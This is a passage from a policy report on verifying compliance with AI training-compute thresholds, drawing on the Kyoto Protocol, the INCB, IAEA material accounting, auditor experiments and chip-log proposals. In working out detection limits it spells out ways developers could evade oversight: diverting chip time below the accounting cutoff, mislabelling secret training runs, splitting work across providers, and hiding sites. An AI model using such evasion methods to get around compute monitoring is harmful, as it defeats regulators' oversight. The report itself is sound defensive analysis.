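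The guidance tells teams to replace only the part of an estimate that is wrong. For compute, that would mean keeping a developer's chip-hours if they match the provider's bills and replacing only an implausible utilisation figure. If a country hasn't supplied its national data, the guidance tells teams to use international databases rather than spend time searching for it. But the selection criteria favour statistics that countries originally produced, so a government that misreports its fuel use everywhere could influence the figure that replaces its own.

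After choosing a method, the team multiplies the resulting estimate by a conservativeness factor that depends on the uncertainty. The factor raises estimates of emissions in years that count towards the country's target and lowers them for the base year, against which the target was set, because higher base-year emissions would give the country a larger allowance. An adjustment also can't leave the country better off than its original submission would have.

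The table applies the factors for target years to the running example, which uses 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Without a factor, the model's training compute passes 10^26 FLOP on day 59.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor | Estimate that becomes 10^26 FLOP | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 | 9.8 × 10^25 | 58 |
| 10% to 30% | 1.06 | 9.4 × 10^25 | 56 |
| 30% to 50% | 1.12 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 53 |
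| 50% to 100% | 1.21 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 49 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 | 7.3 × 10^25 | 43 |

The factors come from the 75th percentile of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that suits quantities that can't fall below zero. If u is the uncertainty that the guidance assigns to a band, written as a fraction, the published values match

factor = (1 + u)^0.344

For the 30% to 50% band, u is 0.4 and the factor is 1.4^0.344 ≈ 1.12. The exponent is 0.674 / 1.96, the distance from the median to the 75th percentile divided by the distance from the median to the upper end of a 95% range. The true figure still has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the adjusted one. This adjustment is milder than the sulphur dioxide rule, which uses the 90th percentile or higher for long gaps. It is probably adequate for a trigger threshold, but a training ceiling may need a higher percentile.

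Countries had two chances to object. The review team sent its list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, and the country had six weeks to respond. The team then had eight weeks to calculate the adjustment and draft its report, after which the country had four weeks to comment. If they still disagreed, the treaty's Compliance Committee decided. A country could later replace an adjustment for a target year with a better estimate of its own if it submitted the estimate no later than its 2012 inventory and the review team accepted it. Base-year adjustments became final once the country's allowance was fixed.

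These steps add up to 43 weeks, during which the fictional developer's cluster could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute authority could keep the two rounds of comments, but it would have to limit each round to days.

### Drug estimates for governments that send none

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) supervises the UN drug treaties. Every year each government sends the Board estimates of how much of each narcotic drug, such as morphine, its country will need for medicine and science. Once the Board confirms these estimates, they limit how much the country may manufacture and import. If a government sends none, the Board sets them itself.

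The treaty doesn't prescribe a formula for setting missing estimates. According to the INCB's *Estimated World Requirements of Narcotic Drugs* (1974), the Board establishes them as far as it can, and in cooperation with the government where practicable. That year, reminders brought in most of the missing estimates. By the deadline of 1 August, only 73 of 188 countries and territories (39%) had sent estimates for 1975. The Board wrote to all the others, telegraphed about thirty administrations in September and sent a final reminder to seventeen in October. By mid-November it had to set estimates for only 13 countries and 4 territories. In 2024, 33 countries operated on estimates that the INCB had set for them.

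These estimates can do harm if they are too low or too high. For a parallel system covering psychotropic substances, the INCB notes that a figure below actual needs can delay medicine imports, while one far above them raises the risk of diversion to illegal markets. The INCB (2026) suggests that some countries' low use of opioid painkillers may reflect estimates that don't match medical need, since there is no shortage of raw material. An authority that sets a developer's figure under a training ceiling faces a similar trade-off between halting lawful work and missing excess computation.

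The WHO's *Guidelines on the pharmacological treatment of persisting pain in children* explain that the Board notifies the national authority of the estimate it has set and asks the authority to review it. A government that disagrees can send supplementary or amended estimates during the year. But by November 2024, South Sudan had still not sent its own assessment for psychotropic substances, thirteen years after the Board set one.

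The import limit doesn't depend on the cooperation of the government that failed to report, because exporting countries check the limit before they allow a shipment. WHO warns that they will refuse to send more once a country has used up its quota for the year. Compute providers could enforce a training ceiling in the same way. If a developer sent no reports, the authority could assign it a limit in chip-hours and forbid providers to rent it more until it reported. This wouldn't stop a developer from training on chips it owns, just as an import limit doesn't stop a country from growing its own opium poppies.

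### Bills and cluster records

For AI training, a compute provider's records are usually the best replacement for the developer's. They show the type of chip and the hours billed, from which the authority can work out the largest possible total. In 58 days the fictional developer's 50,000 chips accumulate 69.6 million chip-hours. At peak speed, that gives

69.6 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

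The peak-speed figure is an upper bound for those chips at 16 bits, so the authority can use it to clear a developer without knowing its utilisation. A total of 10^26 FLOP requires at least 28 million H100-hours at peak speed, or about 14 million with 8-bit numbers. If a developer rents all its chips and has used fewer hours than the relevant minimum, the authority can conclude that it is below the threshold. The fictional developer passes 28 million hours on day 24, and from then on its bills alone can't show that it is below the threshold.

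Invoices usually overstate how much computing went into training, because customers pay for reserved chips even when they stand idle and may use some of them to serve a finished model or run experiments. Records of traffic between chips can help identify training, since a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. These records are less useful for reinforcement learning, because much of it resembles inference.

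An invoice that states only an amount of money is much weaker evidence than one that states chip-hours. A bill for $140 million would represent 70 million chip-hours at $2 an hour but about 47 million at $3, and list prices may not show which rate applied because large customers negotiate their own. The authority should therefore ask for the number of chip-hours billed.

The bound also fails if the developer uses chips that the provider doesn't bill. The developer may rent from a second provider or through a subsidiary with another name, or it may own its chips. Google, for example, trains models on chips that it designs and operates. When the developer and the provider are the same company, the provider records deserve no more trust than the training log, so the authority needs evidence from someone else, most obviously an electricity supplier.

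### Converting electricity into FLOP

An electricity meter covers owned and rented chips alike. To convert its readings, the authority needs to know how much power each chip accounts for. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, but its server, memory and network equipment need power too. Suppose the total is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and that cooling and other losses add 20%, for 1.68 kilowatts. If the fictional developer's site consumes 117 gigawatt-hours in 58 days, the conversion is:

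- 117,000,000 kWh / 1.68 kW ≈ 69.6 million chip-hours
- 69.6 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The answer agrees with the actual total only because every assumption in the example is correct. If equipment per chip could draw anywhere from 1.2 to 1.6 kilowatts, and the overhead could be 10% to 40%, the same meter reading represents between 52 and 89 million chip-hours. Adding the typical range for utilisation, 20% to 60%, gives

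3.7 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The top of the range is five times the bottom. Inspecting the site could narrow the power assumptions, but meter readings are weak evidence of utilisation because a chip waiting for data still draws considerable power.

Assuming the wrong chip type can cause an even larger error. If the site housed a newer chip that performs 60% more operations per kilowatt-hour than the authority assumed, the true total would be about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not the 9.9 × 10^25 it calculated. A switch to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double the number of operations with little change in the electricity bill. Overlooking either change leads to an underestimate, so an authority that doesn't know the equipment should assume the most efficient chip the developer could have obtained.

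Electricity data also has gaps. A site that generates power with its own gas turbines takes less from the grid than it uses, so the authority would need the turbine readings as well. At a site with several tenants, the supplier's meter gives only their combined total. A developer can also train a model across several sites, each of which uses too little power to attract attention. For these reasons, an electricity estimate is more useful for disproving a claim that the chips stood idle than for establishing whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

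### Inferring compute from performance

If the authority can't get any physical records, it can examine the finished model. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many training runs that relate computation to a model's performance. Researchers normally use them to predict how well a larger model will perform, but an outsider can use them in reverse to estimate how much computation it would normally take to train a model this good.

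Small errors grow when the calculation runs backwards. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05 when developers divide the compute efficiently. Solving for C gives

C ∝ loss^−20

A 5% error in the loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 2.7. Outsiders often can't measure a closed model's loss, so they have to rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Suppose ten times as much compute usually adds 20 points to a benchmark score, and models trained with the same compute typically vary by 10 points in either direction. A score typical of 10^26 FLOP would then be compatible with training compute anywhere from 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

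The formulas also go out of date quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, an authority that estimated a model's compute by comparing its performance with that of models a year older would overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.8.

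Distillation causes a similar overestimate, because a small model can score well after relatively little training of its own, and the EU rule doesn't count the training of the model it was distilled from. Extra computation when the model answers a question, or test questions that leaked into its training data, can also raise the score. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP from one trained with 10^27.

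The model's performance is the only substitute for the developer's records that doesn't depend on who owns the chips or where they are. But the authority can't measure performance until it can test the model, which is too late to keep training under a compute ceiling. Even for a trigger threshold, a high score is a reason to request records but poor evidence of how much compute the developer used.

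### What outside researchers can estimate

Epoch AI, whose data on 23 models were used in the comparison of estimation methods above, also publishes training-compute estimates for models whose developers disclose little. It uses whatever information is available, whether parameter and token counts, chips and training time, or benchmark scores. Its database labels estimates as confident, likely or speculative. According to its documentation, there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of about 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one and 31 of a speculative one.

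OpenAI never published the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from unofficial reports about the hardware and the length of the run, with a 90% range of roughly 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The central estimate is about twice the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the low end of the range is below it. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark comparisons with guesses about the hardware and estimated about 5 × 10^25. If that estimate is right to within a factor of 3, the model exceeded the EU threshold and may have exceeded 10^26. If the error could be as large as a factor of 10, the model could be above or below either threshold.

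As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a training-compute estimate with a stated method for that year's closed frontier models. When Sacks objected to the proposed federal threshold, he put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP but did not publish a calculation for any particular model.

An authority could apply Kyoto's approach to such estimates. Because Epoch AI states 90% ranges instead of 95% ones, the exponent becomes 0.674 / 1.645, or 0.41. The factor is 3^0.41 ≈ 1.6 for a confident estimate and 10^0.41 ≈ 2.6 for a likely one. A likely estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore rise to just over the 10^26 threshold. This would be a reasonable rule for deciding whom to ask for records, because a developer that stayed below the threshold can show this with its chip-hours and utilisation logs. Using it to classify developers would be harsh, since the central estimate in this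 example is less than half the threshold.

Outside estimates can also have the same weakness as Kyoto's international databases. Researchers depend heavily on what developers publish or what employees tell journalists, so two estimates from different organisations may rest on the same rumour. The authority should trace each estimate to its sources before treating it as independent evidence. Otherwise, a developer could influence several estimates by letting one false figure circulate.

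### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An authority without enough engineers to examine the bills, meters and logs may require developers to hire auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much the way auditors are chosen and paid matters. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission environmental audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

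The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

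Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed that a plant complied.

The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the improvement. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is difficult to say how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements contributed.

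Compute audits would create the same conflict of interest. A developer would prefer an auditor who finds 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to one who finds 1.01 × 10^26, and a small change in assumed utilisation is enough to produce that difference. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Legislators could instead have the authority assign auditors, who would be paid from a common fund financed by a fee on every developer. But there are only a handful of large developers and few qualified auditors, so assignment would be far less random than in Gujarat, and an auditor might hope to work for the developer later.

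Repeat measurements would also need preparation because a finished training run, unlike a smokestack, can't be measured again a week later. The authority would have to require developers and providers to preserve raw chip logs and meter readings in a form they can't alter later. A second auditor could then recalculate a random sample of days without seeing the first auditor's result.

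## Checking reported use against chips and data centres

An authority can use bills, meters and logs to estimate how much computing a developer's known chips performed. It still has to find out whether the developer reported all of it. A developer could file accurate reports on one model and omit a second it trained on the same chips, or it could train the second in a building the authority doesn't know about. Nuclear inspectors face the same problems with uranium and plutonium, and for a long time they paid much more attention to known sites than to hidden ones.

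### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't move nuclear material from civilian use into weapons. Its basic tool is an account of everything that enters and leaves part of a plant between two stocktakes. The IAEA (2022) gives the equation in the current edition of its safeguards glossary:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between the stock calculated from the books and the stock the operator measures.

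Suppose a fictional plant recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. It starts the year with 120 kg, takes in 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 124 kg in its closing stocktake:

(120 + 800 − 790) − 124 = 6 kg

Whether the missing 6 kg matters depends on how accurately the plant can measure its material. If the material comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other value. A plant that handles powders or liquids will nearly always show a small loss or gain because no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% for plants that enrich uranium, 1% for plants that recover plutonium and 25% for separate waste stores. For the fictional plant, 1% of 800 kg is 8 kg, so measurement error could easily explain a shortfall of 6 kg.

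### How much and how soon

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the aim of these checks from INFCIRC/153, the document that sets out governments' obligations: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The fictional plant's standard error is therefore as large as one significant quantity.

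Two definitions in the glossary show what timely detection means in practice, though the term has no entry of its own. Detection time is the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, for example from the diversion of material until it is ready. For its standard inspection rules, the IAEA bases this on conversion time, the time a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested the necessary facilities. Conversion time is estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

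For a compute rule, the natural significant quantity is the threshold itself. The conversion time is then how long the diverted chips need to reach it. For H100s at 40% utilisation:

| Diverted chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 3,300 | 89 days | 2.4 years |

A quarterly account would reveal the diversion of 3,300 chips at about the time they reached the EU threshold, but it would be far too slow if a developer diverted its whole cluster. The IAEA has the same difficulty with nuclear material. It uses the full account to look for slow, repeated removals, and interim inspections to catch the sudden removal of a large amount. A compute authority could combine a quarterly account with simpler, more frequent checks that a cluster is running the job its owner declared.

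### An account of chip time

Chips can be counted one by one, so a chip inventory resembles an inventory of nuclear fuel assemblies. If a site had 50,000 chips, received 2,000 and scrapped 500, it should have 51,500. If inspectors count 51,300, measurement error can't explain the missing 200, and the owner has to say where they went.

Time on the chips is harder to account for. Nobody can store an unused chip-hour, so the account has no opening or closing stock of time. The authority instead calculates the accounting residual, which is the chip time known to have been available minus the chip time that reports explain. Over 90 days, the fictional developer's 50,000 chips provide 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 1.08 × 10^8 chip-hours. Suppose its reports divide them up like this:

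| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 108.0 |
| Training of the declared model | 92.0 |
| Serving customers | 9.0 |
| Tests and experiments | 3.5 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.5 |
| Accounting residual | 2.0 |

Several entries will contain small errors. Chips break down without anyone noting the time, and jobs that run past the end of the period may appear in the wrong account. If the standard error of the whole account is 2% of the available time, or 2.16 million chip-hours, a residual of 2 million chip-hours is slightly below one standard error. About one honest account in six would show a residual at least that large. At 40% utilisation, the available time corresponds to about 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP and the standard error to about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

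To decide which residuals to investigate, the authority needs a cutoff. If it accepts false alarms in 5% of honest accounts, the cutoff is 1.645 standard errors above zero. A diversion of exactly that size would exceed the cutoff only half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of it as to add to it. To be caught 95% of the time, the diversion has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

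- 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors
- 3.29 × 3.1 × 10^24 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

A good account of one large site can therefore miss a training run the size of the EU threshold. The diverted time comes to 7.1 million chip-hours, or about 3,300 chips running throughout the 90 days. At 60% utilisation instead of 40%, those chips would perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Similarly, the fictional plutonium plant could lose 26 kg, more than three significant quantities, before its account had the same 95% chance of detecting the loss.

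The 2% standard error is an assumption, and it may be optimistic for an untried scheme. If it were the 6% that Dean and Larsen hoped to achieve with extra auditing, the smallest diversion the authority could reliably detect would be 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

More computation can also go undetected at a larger site if the percentage error stays the same. With 500,000 chips and the same 2% error, the smallest reliably detectable diversion is 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold in all three US states.

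A developer could spread a diversion over several accounts, for example by taking one standard error, 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, every quarter, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 in a year. Each quarterly account would have a 26% chance of exceeding the cutoff. The IAEA also adds up MUF over successive periods. If the errors in the four quarters are independent, a test of the annual total would detect the diversion 64% of the time. If the same error recurs every quarter, the total error grows as fast as the diversion, and the chance of detection stays at 26%.

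### False explanations

The residual covers only chip time that the reports leave unexplained, so it doesn't change if the developer reports 7 million chip-hours of secret training as "serving customers". The IAEA distinguishes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), where an operator keeps truthful books and relies on measurement error to hide the loss, from "diversion into D", where the operator falsifies the books. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors' own measurements, so inspectors have to measure the material themselves to find the falsification.

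Nuclear inspectors also watch for what the IAEA calls MUF tuners, which are entries an operator can adjust to produce whatever figure it wants for material unaccounted for (MUF). Waste that no inspector has checked is one example. Repairs, idle time and failed experiments could serve the same purpose in a compute account, so the authority should ask for a repair ticket, a power reading or a job log before it accepts large entries for them. Another known trick is to borrow material from a second plant during an inspection. The authority can guard against this with chips by recording serial numbers and counting the chips at all of a developer's sites on the same day.

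Software could help to find mislabelled work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. But even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if secret training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the other 980, so most of the flagged jobs are not training. The tests also took place in cooperative conditions, and according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on jobs designed to look like other work.

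### Logs on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check the entries directly. It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
- Governments track chips through the supply chain so that a developer can't hide some of them from inspection.

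An inspector then examines a random sample of the developer's chips. For each snapshot, the developer must provide the matching transcript, and both sides check that the training it describes would have produced that snapshot. A snapshot without a valid transcript points to an undeclared run. To protect trade secrets, the developer hands over hashes, short codes calculated from the files, instead of the files themselves.

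The sample can be surprisingly small. For choosing how many items to check, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that would have to be false for the diversion to succeed, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. With 50,000 chips, of which 3,300 took part in a secret run, and β at 5%, n is 46. An inspector who reads the logs of 46 chips therefore has the same 95% chance of finding the run as the authority has with the full account. If the run used only 500 chips, the inspector would need 299 logs. Over 90 days, those 500 chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half a standard error of the account, which would almost certainly miss the run.

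A developer might instead divert a little time from every chip. The same 7.1 million chip-hours would then take up 6.6% of each chip's time over the period. If a chip saved one snapshot a day at a random moment, at least one of its 90 snapshots would almost certainly fall within the secret run.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every false log. If the inspector recognised only half of them, the chance of detection with 46 chips would fall from 95% to 79%. A developer that could tamper with the logs might reduce that chance to zero.

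No such system exists yet. Shavit presents the design as a list of problems for others to solve, and Ansari places proof-of-training methods among those that still need research and development. Shavit also noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. The system could not reliably detect training runs that fit within the combined capacity of these chips. For example, a developer that gathered 20,000 untracked H100s could perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days without creating any logs.

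A simpler kind of log would record only the number of operations. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small circuits on a chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data. With either design, the authority would no longer have to rely on assumed utilisation, but it would still need reports or transcripts to assign the operations to a model.

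How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects commercial companies to tamper mainly by changing software, which signed software and other existing protections can largely prevent. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware should be designed so that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals, but doesn't need to make tampering impossible.

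### Six layers of checks

The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that an authority should not depend on any one technology. It divides the task into four questions: whether the declared uses are accurate, whether the declared models and data comply with the rules, whether known data centres have undeclared uses, and whether there are undeclared data centres. The accounting residual addresses only the third question, while chip logs also help with the first.

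They propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Traces of each chip's activity | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Analysis probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
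| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily verify it |

Sensors come closest to nuclear material accounting. Trusted computers would estimate how much work a cluster did from measurements such as its power use, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. This requires predicting how efficiently a given job should run and what power pattern it should produce, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

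According to Baker and colleagues, each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built, and the layers are largely independent. If three layers each detect 60% of violations and fail independently, all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of violations. If whatever defeats one also defeats the others, they miss 40%. Whistleblower programmes and interviews seem particularly likely to fail together, because a small and loyal team could hide a violation from both.

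The layers that rely on people are nearly ready to use because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that the checks could expose confidential information or concentrate power, and recommend limiting them to very large uses, meaning thousands of chips over several months. The diversion of 3,300 chips for 90 days is near the bottom of that range.

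### What an authority could use now

As of April 2026, Ansari rated the main methods as follows:

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Provider records, workload classification with cooperative providers, coarse power monitoring, customs data, physical inspection |
| Near-term engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, workload classification that resists evasion |
| Research and development | Counters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG |

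An authority could start a basic account of chip use immediately from provider records and inspections, but it would have no trustworthy way to learn what each chip did between visits. Ansari notes that the H100 can already produce signed evidence about the software it runs, but that this protected mode did not yet support jobs on more than one chip. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so the mode could not yet be used to check it.

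A chip register would assign each advanced chip an identifier and track it from manufacture to disposal. Recording chips at the factory would be fairly manageable, since Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The monthly shipment reports under the US export rule of November 2026 provide some of the data. It would be harder to record later resales, moves and replacements of broken chips.

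Location checks could test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds must have come from within 600 km. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that a few dozen servers would suffice and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system can show that a chip is probably still in the right region, but not which building it is in or what it is computing. If a chip stops responding, the authority should treat it as missing until someone inspects it.

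### Sites outside the account

All these methods work best at sites that the authority already knows about. Nuclear safeguards had the same bias. The IAEA concentrated on material at declared facilities, where the accounts can balance even if a second plant is operating in secret, until the early 1990s, when some governments with full safeguards agreements were found to have undeclared material and activities elsewhere.

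In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether governments' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, under which governments supply more information and give inspectors wider access. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared activity in a country that has accepted the protocol, it can conclude that all the nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. Otherwise, it can draw that conclusion only about the declared material.

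Many countries still have only the weaker assurance. According to Hiroshima for Peace, in the early 2020s the IAEA had reached the full conclusion for 72 countries, was still assessing whether 60 others had undeclared material, and had no additional protocol in force with another 45. For the last two groups, about 60% of the total, the assurance covered only what they had declared.

For AI, an authority could look for hidden sites by adding up all the advanced chips delivered to a country and subtracting those at known sites. But suppose manufacturers have delivered two million chips and the standard error of this account is 2%, or 40,000 chips. With the same error rates as before, the smallest shortfall the authority could reliably detect is about 132,000 chips, more than two and a half times the fictional developer's cluster. To notice 50,000 missing chips, it would have to cut the standard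 error to about 0.8%. A register of individual chips could achieve this, because each missing chip would appear as a separate discrepancy. Ansari also describes work by Ramli that uses customs data to identify countries through which buyers route chips to avoid export controls.

Power use can reveal a large site but is less helpful for a small one. At the 1.68 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s draw 84 megawatts, which an electricity supplier is unlikely to overlook. The 3,300 chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days draw only about 5.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre might use. Almost all of this power turns into heat, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging from a distance can detect it at undeclared data centres. The images can't show what the machines are doing, so inspectors would have to visit the sites detected this way.

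Ansari's descriptions of heat imaging, power monitoring and customs data give no detection times, so an authority has no sound basis for expecting these methods to expose a hidden site within weeks. A 50,000-chip site needs only 58 days of operation to reach 10^26 FLOP. Building such a site normally takes much longer, so the best time to find it is during construction.

According to the IAEA, a government must provide preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build it. A similar rule for data centres could require the owner to declare any site above a certain power capacity before construction begins. The authority could then compare the declarations with satellite images, grid connections and chip orders. Failing to declare a site would be a breach in itself, so the authority could act without first showing what anyone had trained there.

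### Work divided among several providers

A developer can also avoid attention by dividing its work among several compute providers, without hiding any chips. If three providers each supply 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but each provider sees only about a third of it. The accounting residual would not reveal this either, because each provider can account for every hour it sold. Ansari compares the practice to splitting a bank deposit into smaller sums to stay below a reporting limit.

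The authority has to add up the shares, so it needs to know which accounts belong to the same customer. Banks check who their customers are and who ultimately owns them for similar reasons. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In the example, none of the three providers would issue a warning if the warning point were half of 10^26 FLOP, but all three would if it were a quarter. A low warning point produces more reports about ordinary customers, so an authority may prefer to receive every large customer's total and do the addition itself. It would still have no figures from providers in countries that don't cooperate.

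Some critics doubt that any such system can last. Ansari cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. New training methods lend this argument some support because they need much less communication between chips. Start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the largest models, but Ansari warns that if they continue to improve, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. Power readings and satellite images would then be much less useful. A chip register would be less affected, because a developer that spreads its chips across many small sites still has to buy or rent them.

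## Choosing the reporting schedule and the point of intervention

Even if an authority knows where every chip is and every provider reports honestly, it can follow a training run only up to the last day a report covers, and the developer keeps training after that. To enforce a ceiling, the authority has to intervene before the reported total reaches it. How early it must intervene depends largely on the reporting schedule.

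### What a late report costs

When a report has just arrived, its data age (the time since the last moment it covers) equals the submission delay. It then grows by a day every day until the next report. Just before that report arrives,

data age = reporting period + submission delay

Suppose the fictional developer's providers send monthly reports, each due 30 days after the month ends. Data age then reaches 60 days, in which the 50,000 chips perform

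60 × 1.71 × 10^24 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

The computation not yet reported alone exceeds the 10^26 FLOP limit. If training begins on the first day of a month, the first report arrives on day 60, just after training has passed 10^26 FLOP, and shows a total of 5.1 × 10^25. The second report arrives on day 90 and shows the breach, but by then training has used 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP.

A developer with 5,000 chips would use 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 60 days. An authority could reasonably accept monthly reports from the smaller developer and require weekly or daily ones from the larger.

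### Setting the alarm level

The alarm level is the estimated total, set below the threshold, at which the authority intervenes. Each time a report arrives, the authority can act on it or wait for the next one. The next report will cover one more reporting period and arrive after the submission delay, and the authority will then need time to decide what to do. Waiting is safe only if the model can't cross the threshold during all of that time, so

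alarm level = threshold − highest plausible daily use × (reporting period + submission delay + decision time)

With weekly reports due in 2 days and 5 days to decide, the total delay is 14 days. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the alarm level depends on the utilisation that the authority assumes:

- at 40%: 10^26 − 14 × 1.71 × 10^24 ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- at 60%: 10^26 − 14 × 2.56 × 10^24 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

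The authority must use the highest daily rate the developer could plausibly reach, because the formula covers days the developer hasn't yet reported. The 60% figure is the top of the typical range for language models. At peak speed, the alarm level would be 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 14 days, so no alarm level would be low enough. A rule could avoid such extreme assumptions by requiring the developer to announce new chips or changes of number format beforehand, so the authority can recalculate.

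These alarm levels assume accurate reports. If the true total may be up to 30% above the reported one, as under the EU's margin, the authority has to divide by 1.3:

- 7.6 × 10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP
- 6.4 × 10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The division applies to the reported total, not to the allowance for delay, which the authority calculates from the number and speed of the chips.

The next table shows when the authority would intervene if the developer ran steadily at 40% and reported accurately.

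| Authority's assumptions | Reported total that triggers action (FLOP) | Last day covered by the report | Intervention by day | Actual total that day (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
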